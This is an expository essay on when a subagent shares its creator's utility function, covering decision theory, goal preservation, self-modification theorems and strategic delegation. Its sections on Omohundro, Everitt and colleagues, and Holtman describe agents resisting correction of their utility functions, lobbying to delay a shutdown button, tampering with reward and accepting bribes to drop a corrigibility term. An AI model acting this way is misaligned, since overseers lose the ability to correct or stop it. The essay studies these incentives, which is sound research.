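# When a subagent optimises a different utility function from its creator

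## What it means for two agents to have different utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an agent with that function prefers the option with the higher expected number. Economists use utility functions to describe people and firms, and artificial intelligence researchers design programs that compute with them. Instead of doing everything itself, an agent can often hire a helper, write a program, train a model or rewrite its own code, and whatever it hires or builds may then make its own choices. The agent that hires or builds is the creator (economists say "principal"), and the agent that acts for it is the subagent.

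Writers disagree about whether to expect a subagent to share its creator's utility function. Some argue that a rational creator passes its utility function on, since a subagent with the same aims will serve those aims best. Others argue that the creator sometimes gains by choosing a different one, as a seller may gain by sending a negotiator who hates making concessions. Some think that creators try to pass their utility functions on and fail, and others doubt that a real agent has a single utility function to pass on. Each position assumes a test for whether two agents have the same utility function. The most obvious tests are all misleading: whether the agents assign the same numbers to outcomes, whether they behave the same way, and whether they run the same program.

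### Expected utility and its scale

To find the expected utility of an option, multiply the utility of each outcome it may lead to by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results:

EU = p₁·U(O₁) + p₂·U(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how utilities are assigned. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can't tell from this ordering whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, we can look for the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller finds a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then on a scale where Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4.

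The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 multiplies the old values by 4 and adds 1, so Bangkok becomes 4. In general, replacing U with aU + b, where a is positive, changes the expected utility of every option from EU to a·EU + b, because the probabilities add up to 1. The options stay in the same order, so both functions lead to the same choice in every possible situation. They are the same utility function on two scales, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for temperature.

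John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function U. Every other function that gives the same ranking has the form aU + b, where a is positive. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. Continuity requires that, for any outcome ranked between two others, some gamble between those two be exactly as good. Independence requires that mixing the same third prospect into two gambles not reverse the preference between them. An agent with incomplete preferences, which cannot compare some pairs of outcomes, has no single utility function in this sense.

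Two agents can rank all certain outcomes the same way and still have different utility functions, because they may prefer different gambles. Suppose one agent assigns prizes A, B, C and D utilities of 0, 2, 4 and 5. It prefers an even chance of B or C, with an expected utility of 3, to an even chance of A or D, with an expected utility of 2.5. A second agent assigns the same utilities except that it gives D a 10. It ranks the prizes in the same order, but it prefers the gamble on A or D, whose expected utility is 5 by its numbers.

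A subagent inherits its creator's utility function when its own function ranks all gambles over outcomes as the creator's does. If the rankings differ, the difference is a deliberate divergence when the creator chose it in the hope of gain, and value drift when it came about without the creator wanting it. Strength of feeling does not affect whether two utility functions match. Two travellers with identical preferences could book each other's holidays, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad option. Utility only measures how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to others. The entry *utility function* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, gives the example of chocolate ice cream, which an agent does not pursue in order to get utility.

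### Helpers, components and successors

Subagents come in three kinds. A helper works alongside its creator, as a courier works for a shop. A component is part of its creator, such as the route-finding routine inside a planning program. A successor takes over from its creator. The creator's own later self, perhaps modified, counts as a successor.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, explains why a future self can be treated as a separate agent. An agent outside its environment could take its own persistence for granted, but an agent inside it is made of the same stuff as everything else, so its present choices affect what it will become just as they affect a machine it is building. For such an agent "the future self is not privileged", and Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building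 a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals stable.

Different kinds of subagent can go wrong in different ways. Demski and Garrabrant discuss helpers and successors under delegation, where the difficulty is that the new agent may be much more capable than its creator. With components, the worry is that parts of a single agent may work against each other.

### A courier and its employer

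Suppose a creator's utility is the number of parcels delivered, minus 2 for each breakage. The creator appoints a courier whose utility is only the number of parcels delivered. The courier can choose between two plans.

| Plan | Delivered | Broken | Worth to the creator | Worth to the courier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Fast | 12 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The courier takes the fast plan, which gives the creator an expected utility of 6. The creator would have chosen the careful plan, which gives 8. The creator's loss is the difference in expected utility, measured by the creator's own function, between the best option open to the subagent and the one the subagent chooses. Here the loss is 2.

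The size of the loss depends on the scale of the creator's utility function. If that function is multiplied by 10, the loss of 2 becomes 20, though nothing in the world has changed. The loss is therefore meaningful only when compared with another difference on the same scale. If the creator would deliver nothing without a courier, and that outcome is worth 0, then the courier could have brought a gain of 8, and the loss is a quarter of that gain.

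If the fast road is closed, only the careful plan is left, so both agents choose it and the loss is 0, even though the courier still gives no weight to breakages. A less extreme courier, one that subtracts 1.5 for each breakage, chooses well even with the road open, because it scores the fast plan at 7.5 and the careful plan at 8. But its utility function is not a rescaling of the creator's, and a small change to the fast plan makes the two disagree. If the fast plan delivers 13 parcels with the same 3 breakages, this courier scores it at 8.5 and chooses it, while the creator scores it at 7 and would choose the careful plan. Two agents can therefore have different utility functions without any loss, because the functions differ if the agents would disagree on any choice they might face, while the loss depends only on the choices that actually come up.

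### What behaviour leaves open

Watching the courier, however long, does not settle which utility function it has. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) uses utility functions that score histories of actions and observations. For any policy, meaning a rule for picking the next action from the history so far, we can define a utility function that gives 1 if the latest action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1, the maximum, at every step, so the policy is optimal for this function.

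Any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. A courier that always drives fast may be maximising deliveries, or it may be maximising a function that rewards driving fast. Even a courier that drives into the river every morning maximises a function that rewards doing so. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent that can modify itself can therefore make any change to its future policy by changing its future utility function.

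Such a function only restates the agent's behaviour, so nobody could use it to predict a choice they did not already know. Even if such functions are excluded, more than one utility function can fit the same behaviour. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) points out that a function that gives every outcome the same number makes all behaviour optimal. It also quotes a "no free lunch" result, according to which a policy cannot be split uniquely into a planning method and a reward function, and a preference for simple explanations will not reliably pick out the true split. For example, a courier that breaks parcels may be a good planner that does not care about them or a poor planner that does.

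How much of a utility function remains undetermined depends on the evidence. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A reward function gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the discounted sum of these numbers over a whole course of events serves as a utility function. Knowing every optimal action in one environment leaves a great deal undetermined, because each situation can have almost any value as long as the optimal actions attain it and all other actions fall short by any amount. Choices among gambles over whole courses of events are far more informative. They determine the discounted sum for all courses of events that can occur, up to the harmless change from U to aU + b.

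A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who makes none. If errors are more frequent when two options are close in value, the error rate shows how far apart the options are, whereas a faultless judge's choices show only which is better. This works only if the errors follow exactly the assumed pattern, and real people's errors probably do not.

Some of the ambiguity does no harm. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that any reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough for computing an optimal policy. The ambiguity causes trouble when the environment changes. Suppose that on a bumpy road half the parcels arrive intact and half arrive broken. A courier that scores 1 for an intact parcel and −1 for a broken one expects 0 from a trip. A courier with the scores reversed, which likes broken parcels,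 also expects 0, so their expectations don't tell them apart. On a smooth road where nine parcels in ten arrive intact, the first courier expects 0.8 from the trip and the second expects −0.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two reward functions give the same expected reward for every action in one environment. In a second environment, their expected rewards can differ by any amount for any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. The theorem applies when rewards depend on where a step leads. It assumes unlimited data from the first environment, so observing more there would not help. Closing the fast road is a small example, since perfect agreement on the careful road is no evidence about what the courier will do when the fast one reopens.

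Philosophers disagree about what an agent's preferences are. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, they are only the agent's choices or its dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On either view, a record of an agent's past choices is not enough to establish its preferences, because dispositions also cover choices the agent never faced, and explaining a choice requires looking at what produced it.

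### Beliefs, abilities and ways of deciding

A courier may take the fast plan even though it has exactly the same utility function as its creator. It may wrongly believe that new packaging has put an end to breakages, and so expect 12 from the fast plan by the creator's own standard. The creator still loses 2, and the fix is to tell the courier the facts. Or the careful plan may have been open to the courier, but it planned too poorly to find it. The creator again loses 2, and the fix is a better planner. If the courier cannot drive the careful route, that plan was never open to it, so there is no loss in the defined sense, although a more skilful courier would have been worth having.

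Decision theory represents an agent's beliefs and desires separately. Leonard Savage's version distinguishes states of the world, about which an agent has beliefs, from outcomes, about which it has desires. Everitt and colleagues likewise use separate symbols for an agent's belief, utility function and policy. Inferring beliefs and desires from an agent's preferences is harder. Savage could derive a single set of probabilities from preferences, but only by assuming, among other things, that an outcome is equally desirable in every state. Richard Jeffrey's theory drops Savage's framework, and in it the same preferences can fit two sets of probabilities that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. A courier's haste could then be interpreted as either indifference to breakage or optimism about the packaging.

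Two agents can also have the same utility function and beliefs but decide differently. Suppose two robots run the same program, and each may keep 1 unit of money or give the other 2. A robot that treats the other's choice as fixed will keep its unit, because keeping it leaves the robot 1 unit better off whatever the other does. A robot that reasons as if its decision settles what both of them do will give, because both then end up with 2 units instead of 1. Demski and Garrabrant describe the dispute over such cases as being about where an agent draws the boundary around itself. A creator that switches its subagent from one way of reasoning to the other changes the subagent's behaviour but not its utility function.

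### The same program with different goals

Behaviour does not settle whether two agents share a utility function, and Skalse (2018) argues in *Two agents can have the same source code*, a short LessWrong post, that running the same code does not settle it either. Skalse defines a utility function as a function from possible states of the world to numbers, and an agent optimises it if the agent pushes the world towards states with higher numbers. Suppose two copies of an agent whose goal is to "gain resources" share an environment. Each copy pushes towards a world in which it holds the resources itself. These are different states, so by this definition the copies optimise different utility functions.

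Robert Miles explained in a comment on the post that when a program's goal contains a term like "me" or "I", it is not a function from states of the world to numbers until someone specifies which agent is running the program. Suppose the goal is to maximise "the resources of whoever runs this", and let r₁ and r₂ be the resources held by the first and second copies. The first copy then maximises r₁ and the second maximises r₂. Another commenter, Vaniver, gave the example of clones called Alice and Bob who fight over dollars because each wants them in their own wallet. Linda Linsefors added the example of systems that learn from reward, where each works for its own reward signal and the two signals are physically distinct.

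If Alice and Bob each want to fill their own wallet, they have different utility functions, even though in an everyday sense they want the same thing, as two candidates for one job do. The difference matters to a creator because if Alice copies herself in order to fill her wallet, the copy will take money out of it to fill its own.

Chris van Merwijk went further and suggested that two identical worms in different places would have different utility functions because their surroundings differ, even without a word like "me" in the program. The commenter philh replied that such agents could be optimising the same function by taking different actions. This seems right, since two couriers with identical aims will drive down different streets if they start from different depots. Alice and Bob, by contrast, have different utility functions because they rank the same states of the world differently.

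The remedy is to replace a word like "my", whose referent depends on who uses it, with a fixed description. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai lists three ways to design a selfish agent. Its utility function can depend on its own perceptions, on the state of the world in a way that changes as the agent makes observations, or on the state of the world in a fixed way, with a detailed description of the agent written in from the start. Only the third design keeps the same goal when the agent is copied. If Alice is programmed to put dollars in "the wallet with serial number 4071" instead of "my wallet", her copy will fill the same wallet that she does. A subagent that inherits this kind of utility function from a selfish creator therefore serves the creator rather than itself.

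A case from the discussion of Wei Dai's post shows why a selfish agent might want to make this change before it is copied. One of the two copies will have to choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other copy. Before the copying, the agent regards both copies as its future self, so it wants the chooser to pick the 2. But a copy that inherits the goal "my pleasure" will take the 1. To prevent this, the fixed description has to cover both copies, so that each values their combined pleasure, r₁ + r₂.

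The commenter cousin_it argued on similar grounds that copies would come into conflict only if they were not very smart. Smart agents would adopt a weighted sum of all the copies' interests at startup, before seeing any evidence of which copy they were. Skalse answered that the argument isn't limited to copies, since any agents with different preferences have reason to merge them when enforcing cooperation would leave them better off than conflict. Van Merwijk added practical obstacles: an agent may not know that it has copies, may need outside equipment to rewrite itself, or may have an architecture that makes its goals hard to change. Cousin_it granted that the argument was mostly about idealised agents. For other agents, whoever makes the copy has to do the rewording.

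### Tasks and final goals

A subagent's instructions are an equally poor guide to its utility function. An agent values a final goal (often called "terminal") for itself, and pursues an instrumental goal for what it leads to. The LessWrong entry *terminal vs instrumental* gives the example of getting into a car, which people do because they want to drive somewhere, not because they enjoy opening car doors. Creators mostly give subagents instrumental goals. For example, a shop may tell a subagent to deliver parcels because the shop wants satisfied customers.

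If the courier shares the shop's final goal, it delivers parcels because that satisfies customers, and it will turn back on learning that a parcel holds the wrong goods. If delivery has become its final goal, its utility function differs from the shop's, and it will hand the parcel over anyway. On an ordinary day, the courier does exactly the same work in either case.

Demski and Garrabrant give examples from inside a single agent. A system that wants to save the world may spend much of its time making money, and may create a subagent for this. If the subagent cares only about money, it may propose plans that look purely profitable but would destroy the world to make more. A house-building system faces a smaller version of this risk if it has a subagent that cares only about stairs. The subagent needs to care about stairs in the context of houses, and Demski and Garrabrant want subgoals to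 "point back" to the main goal in this way. They recognise that this is difficult, because the purpose of splitting up a problem is to give each part something smaller to work on, and a stair-builder that has to consider the whole goal of house-building is working on the original problem again.

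## The case that a rational creator passes on its utility function

A creator that is choosing a subagent compares the candidates as it compares anything else: it works out what each would bring about and scores the results with its own utility function. Suppose two candidates face the same options and have the same beliefs and abilities, but different utility functions. The candidate that shares the creator's function U will pick the option with the highest expected U. The other candidate, with function V, picks from the same list, so by the creator's measure it can at best match that choice:

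EU(option chosen by the U-subagent) ≥ EU(option chosen by the V-subagent)

The gap between the two sides is the creator's loss, which was 2 for the courier who ignored breakages. On these assumptions, a creator can never gain by appointing a subagent with a different utility function, and may lose.

The inequality fails if the two candidates have different options, if one plans better than the other, or if anyone else behaves differently on learning which utility function the subagent has.

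### Omohundro's argument and his exceptions

The argument is best known from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), which concludes that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Omohundro calls this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that the best way to maximise your utility is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility".

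Changes to an agent matter so much because their effects last as long as it runs, whether the change is a faster algorithm or a subtle, damaging shift in its goals. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. An agent that foresees such harm has reason to study its own workings before altering them. It also has reason to state its goals explicitly, because its later versions will modify themselves too and will need those goals to guide the changes.

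In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) applied this to a robot that wants only to win chess games. If someone tries to change its utility function so that it also plays checkers, the robot resists, because it would then play less chess. If a future of full-time chess is worth 6 to the robot, a future in which it spends half its time on checkers is worth 3, however highly the modified robot would rate checkers.

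The same reasoning can favour changing the utility function. If the robot's owners will otherwise switch it off, it compares 3 with 0 and accepts the checkers. Omohundro gives similar cases, such as a very poor system that takes a marketer's money to promote the marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to escape destruction. These agents still judge by their present utility functions, and they accept a new one because keeping the old one would now lead to a worse result by its own standard.

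Omohundro's talk also allows three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world:

- A utility function may refer to itself. If an agent's utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by rewriting that function.
- Storage may be expensive, in which case the agent may delete parts of the function that it does not expect to use.
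- An agent may add a taste for costly revenge and reveal it, in order to deter attackers. Omohundro credits this case to Carl Shulman, and Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, add that an agent might make itself always honour contracts so that others will deal with it.

Omohundro thinks the self-referring function and the storage problem are unlikely in practice, and he calls all three cases "odd cases". That label seems too dismissive of the third, since most agents have to deal with others who care what those agents want.

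### Hibbard's proof

Omohundro's argument was informal, but Hibbard (2011) gave a proof in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Hibbard had designed agents whose utility functions gave them no reason to deceive themselves about the world, and wanted to know whether such an agent might rewrite its utility function into one that gave it a reason to.

In Hibbard's model, a policy takes the history so far and returns an action and the policy to use next. The agent picks the pair with the highest expected discounted future utility, always measured by its present utility function. Hibbard assumes that the discount rate is constant, that the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Under these assumptions, the agent never changes its policy.

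The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, switching from the agent's policy π\* to another policy π′ would be strictly better. A policy's value is an average over the possible next observations, so π′ must do strictly better than π\* after at least one of them. The utility already received at that point is the same under both policies, so the advantage of π′ must come from the action and next policy it then chooses. But π\* by definition chooses the best action and next policy available, so π′ cannot choose anything better.

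Hibbard defended the strict-improvement rule by asking why an agent would go to the effort of modifying itself for no gain. But without the rule, the proof shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, and other equally good policies may. Everitt and colleagues argue that for someone worried about what a powerful agent might do to itself, ruling out bad outcomes is more useful than knowing that good ones are possible.

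### Three ways to value a change of utility function

Everitt and colleagues set out to prove the stronger result and found that it depends on how the agent calculates value. They use two models of self-modification. In both, every action has one part that affects the world and another that affects the agent. In the policy model, the second part sets the policy that will choose the next action. In the utility model, it sets the agent's next utility function, which the agent then acts on. The agent can make any change at any step, which is more than a real agent could do. They chose this deliberately, because an agent that declines to misuse unlimited power over itself will not misuse a smaller amount.

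Everitt and colleagues also assume "modification independence", which means that the agent's beliefs about what it will observe next, and the utilities it assigns, depend on what has happened in the world and not on which modifications it has made. They could have made the utility function penalise self-modification, but this would also have discouraged useful changes, such as a rewrite that lets the agent make the same decisions faster.

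Let γ be the discount factor, h₁, h₂ and so on the histories after one more step, two more steps and so on, and u₀ the agent's present utility function. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the functions it will have at those later times. A "hedonistic" agent scores each moment with the function it will have by then:

u₁(h₁) + γ·u₂(h₂) + γ²·u₃(h₃) + …

"Ignorant" and "realistic" agents both score every moment with the present function:

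u₀(h₁) + γ·u₀(h₂) + γ²·u₀(h₃) + …

Ignorant and realistic agents differ in their forecasts. An ignorant agent predicts the future as if its current policy would keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent predicts that the modified agent will choose them.

Everitt and colleagues describe a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, which is between 0 and 1. It then discovers a bug that lets it type a certain command to change its utility function to a constant 1, whatever happens on the board.

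Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and continuing to play earns 0.6 per step. A constant amount x per step is worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x, so continuing to play is worth 6. Suppose also that the program stops playing after the rewrite, because it now rates every position equally, and that it earns no reward when it isn't playing. Counting from the first step after the command, the three kinds of agent value their options as follows.

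| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects moves from | Keep playing | Rewrite utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future function | Present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present function | Present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present function | Future policy | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent types the command. No step can score more than 1, so 10 is the highest possible value. Everitt and colleagues prove in general that always choosing the constant function is optimal for such an agent (their Theorem 14). They note that the theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its behaviour, because it would still score the idle future at 1 a step.

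The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite (Theorem 15) because it expects to go on playing well afterwards, so it may type the command by accident. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds for ignorant agents too, because leaving itself alone is one of the ignorant agent's optimal policies. But damaging its own circuits may also be optimal.

The realistic agent refuses because it foresees that its successor will not play, a future that it scores at 0, as a chess player would. If the successor kept making random moves that earned 0.2 a step, the rewrite would be worth 2, and the agent would still refuse.

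Theorem 16 generalises this. If a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, then every action it actually takes later, under whatever policy it has adopted, is worth as much by its original utility function as the action the initial policy would have chosen. To prove this, suppose the agent has acted optimally up to some step and is considering a next policy that would respond badly to some observation. Because the agent gives every possible observation positive probability, the bad response lowers the expected value of adopting that policy. Keeping the present policy would have been better, so an optimal agent would have kept it. The theorem does not rely on Hibbard's rule about strict improvement, and it covers every optimal policy.

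### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the argument's premise that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. They argue that an agent that has given up a goal no longer has that goal, so it does not fail to take the means to any of its goals. They do not predict that agents will abandon their goals. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Southan agreed that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and said that the paper denies only that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

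A critic in that discussion answered by adapting an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and the wall will never be blue. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but turns down something she needs to get one. She makes no mistake on the second day, because she no longer cares about the wall. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They hold that depriving yourself of a means you will need later is normally irrational, but not when the means is the goal itself.

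Another commenter, Petr, compared the paper with work by Everitt and colleagues and suspected that the paper omitted the condition that an agent judges the future by its current goal. Southan replied that an agent could use its current goal and still treat that goal's failure as irrelevant to a future in which the agent no longer has that goal.

It is hard to see how an agent with a utility function over outcomes could do this. If Marian's function gives 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other, then not pressing the button is worth 0 on the first day, whatever she will want on the second. She could treat the failure as irrelevant only if she had a different utility function, one that gave 1 to every future in which she has no unmet goals. So the objection does not apply to agents that maximise expected utility over outcomes, but it does show that the argument for goal preservation applies only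 to those agents, and not to everything that could be said to have a goal. Southan remarked that defending goal preservation this way relies on more assumptions than Omohundro might like, since the claim was meant to cover almost any advanced system.

### What the theorem leaves open

Even for realistic agents, the theorem does not guarantee that the utility function is passed on, because it covers only the actions the agent actually takes, not every gamble it might face. Everitt and colleagues note that a later policy may act badly in situations the agent will never reach. If a change makes no difference to the agent's prospects, then making it is exactly as good as not making it, and an optimal agent may choose either.

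*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) includes simulations with ties of this kind. The simulated agent runs a car factory and can predict the results of its actions perfectly. It scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to stop petrol production, after which each petrol car scores −2. The agent can lobby to delay the button press, so Holtman added a correction term to its reward function that compensates it for what it loses when people press the button. With this term, the agent stops lobbying. The design is realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues, because the agent scores the future by its present reward function and foresees how a successor with a different one would act.

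Holtman then let the agent change the score for electric cars before the button press, without losing any production. The agent was indifferent to changing the score to 0.5 or 1.5, because its successor would build petrol cars either way. It refused to change the score to 2, because its successor might then build electric cars, which the present function scores half as high as petrol cars. A successor that scores electric cars at 1.5 has a different utility function from its creator. It would give up a guaranteed electric car only for at least a 3/4 chance of a petrol car, whereas its creator would accept a 1/2 chance. A creator can therefore make such a successor without any expected loss, and the theorem does not rule this out.

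The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this assumption an important next step. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes how an agent without such foresight can go wrong. The agent modifies itself whenever it can prove, given the evidence so far, that the change immediately raises its utility. Such a change might fit the existing data better, but it may also widen the range of policies the agent can reach so much that the agent can no longer learn reliably from new data. Agents that optimise imperfectly can also fail in other ways, and a creator cannot be fully certain of a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

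The theorem assumes modification independence, so it does not apply to agents whose utility depends on the modification itself. One example is Omohundro's self-referring agent, which wants its stored utility function to have the value zero.

The theorem also does not protect a creator that chose the wrong utility function to begin with. The chess program's utility is the reward it receives, which is not quite the same as winning at chess. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out tampering with the chessboard program so that it always sends a high reward. Even a realistic agent that could secure a reward of 1 at every step this way would value doing so at 10, compared with 6 for honest play, and would not need to change its utility function.

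If the designers notice the mistake and try to correct the function, a realistic agent will resist. If they planned for the agent to learn its values gradually, by changing its utility function in steps, it will want to stop the learning. Everitt and colleagues expect a similar problem with exploration, which designers often build in so that an agent discovers its own errors. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to explore less. The reasoning that leads an agent to pass on its own utility function faithfully therefore makes it harder for its human creators to pass on theirs.

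### The price of a reward function

Holtman also found cases in which the factory agent knowingly gives up its reward function. In one simulation, a creature called the Bribal Cat appears just before the third time step and offers the agent new petrol cars if it will delete the correction term. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6. Its successor, no longer compensated for the button press, starts lobbying to postpone it.

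A petrol car is worth 2, so the agent turns down 8 units and takes 12. Measured by its present reward function, the agent must lose between 8 and 12 units by deleting the term. This doesn't contradict Theorem 16, because the Cat pays for the modification itself. What the agent receives from the world then depends on what it does to its own reward function, so modification independence no longer holds. The agent is as realistic as before, and it accepts the modification because the payment is greater than the loss.

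The agent also prepares for the change. In the first two steps it can foresee that it will accept the bribe, and at some levels of lobbying power it uses those steps to lobby for an earlier button press. This puts its successor in a position where the successor's choices will score best by the reward function the agent is about to give up. A shop that has to hire a reckless courier might close the fast road for the same reason.

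Holtman tried to make the agent harder to bribe by subtracting 10,000 from its score for any change to its reward function. The agent then refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The first 5,000 cars cancel the penalty, and the other 6 are the bribe it required before the penalty was added. The argument for goal preservation shows that an agent has something to lose by changing its utility function, but the loss varies from case to case, and a large enough bribe can outweigh it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concedes a similar point about agents that resist human override, which is that an incentive doesn't predict what an agent will do unless we also know how strong it is.

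Holtman warns that a large penalty could lead an agent to devote extensive resources to guarding its reward function against remote dangers such as giant meteorites. A large penalty also invites blackmail. If someone threatens to alter the reward function unless the agent hands over 2 petrol cars, the agent loses 4 units by complying. With a penalty of 10,000, it does better to comply whenever the threat has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of being carried out.

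## The case for choosing a different utility function to influence others

A faithful subagent is the best choice as long as nobody else reacts to what the subagent wants. But people often do react. For example, a buyer might raise their offer on learning that the seller's negotiator hates making concessions. Economists call it strategic delegation when a creator picks a subagent with different goals because of how others will respond to those goals.

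### Making a threat true

The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will pay no more than $16,000. The claim is false, and the seller may know it. The buyer can make it true by irrevocably and publicly betting a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

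A subagent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling noted that a creator can give its agent orders that nobody can change in time, or send an agent with incentives of its own. For example, an insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. An agent under fixed orders may still share its creator's utility function, but the insurance company wants something that the motorist does not.

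### Two firms and their managers

Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, credits John Vickers (1985), among others, with applying Schelling's idea to competing firms. Vickers considered managers who care about output as well as profit. A small example shows why an owner might appoint such a manager.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each chooses its output without seeing the other's choice. If the outputs are q₁ and q₂, the first firm's profit is

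q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

For any given q₂, the first firm's profit is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2, and the second firm's best output follows the same rule. Both rules hold at once only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4, and each owner earns 16.

Now the first owner appoints a manager who acts as if each unit earned 3 more than it does. The owner can lower the manager's fixed pay to cover the bonus, so the manager costs no more than before. This manager's best output is (15 − q₂)/2, while the rival's is still (12 − q₁)/2. The outputs become 6 and 3, and the price falls to 3. The first owner earns 18 and the second earns 9. The first owner gains from the appointment because the rival knows the manager is inclined to produce more and cuts its own output from 4 to 3.

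The manager's output of 6 earns the owner 18, which is 2.25 less than an output of 4.5 would have earned with the rival still producing 3. But the rival produces only 3 because it expects the manager to produce 6. A faithful manager would maximise the owner's profit given the rival's output, yet would earn the owner only 16.

The second owner can play the same trick. If the bonuses are s₁ and s₂, the first owner's profit works out as

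(12 − s₁ − s₂) × (12 + 2s₁ − s₂) / 9

which is highest when s₁ = 3 − s₂/4. When both owners follow this rule, each sets a bonus of 2.4.

| Bonuses | Outputs | Price | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| 3 and 0 | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 2.4 and 0 | 5.6 and 3.2 | 3.2 | 17.92 and 10.24 |
| 2.4 and 2.4 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners would be better off if neither offered a bonus. But an owner whose rival offers 2.4 earns only 10.24 with a faithful manager, so neither wants to stop alone. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, reached the same profits with a different contract. Their owners pay managers for a mix of profit and sales revenue, so the managers treat production as cheaper than it is.

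Fershtman and Judd also found that the best distortion reverses when firms choose prices instead of outputs. A firm that expects its rival to charge more will charge more itself, so each owner wants a manager who is slow to cut prices. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. Two profit-maximising managers charge 4, and each owner earns 32. If each owner instead penalises its manager by the best amount per unit sold, about 0.55, prices rise to about 4.36 and each owner earns about 33.3. Here both creators gain, at their customers' expense, from subagents that do not share their goals. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast between price and output competition.

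Some firms pay managers for things other than profit. Ritz found that General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all listed market share among the grounds for executive pay in their 2004 statements to shareholders. Ritz calls this evidence suggestive but selective, and it does not show that the boards were trying to influence rivals. The theory also assumes that owners can set managers' bonuses as they like. According to *Managerial Delegation Theory Revisited* (Fanti, Gori and Sodini, 2017), the standard results may fail when owners have to negotiate bonuses with managers.

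### A central banker who dislikes inflation

Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that a country can gain from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Firms and workers agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. Unexpected inflation then makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so a banker with the public's preferences has a reason to cause it. Wage-setters foresee this and ask for higher wages, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

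In a simple version of the model, the public's loss is the square of inflation plus the square of the gap between employment and a target 2 points above normal. Each point of unexpected inflation raises employment by 1 point. If the banker shares these preferences, inflation settles at 2 per cent, the rate at which the banker no longer wants to create unexpected inflation. If the banker gives inflation four times as much weight, it settles at 0.5 per cent. Employment is normal in both cases, so the public's loss falls from 8 to 4.25.

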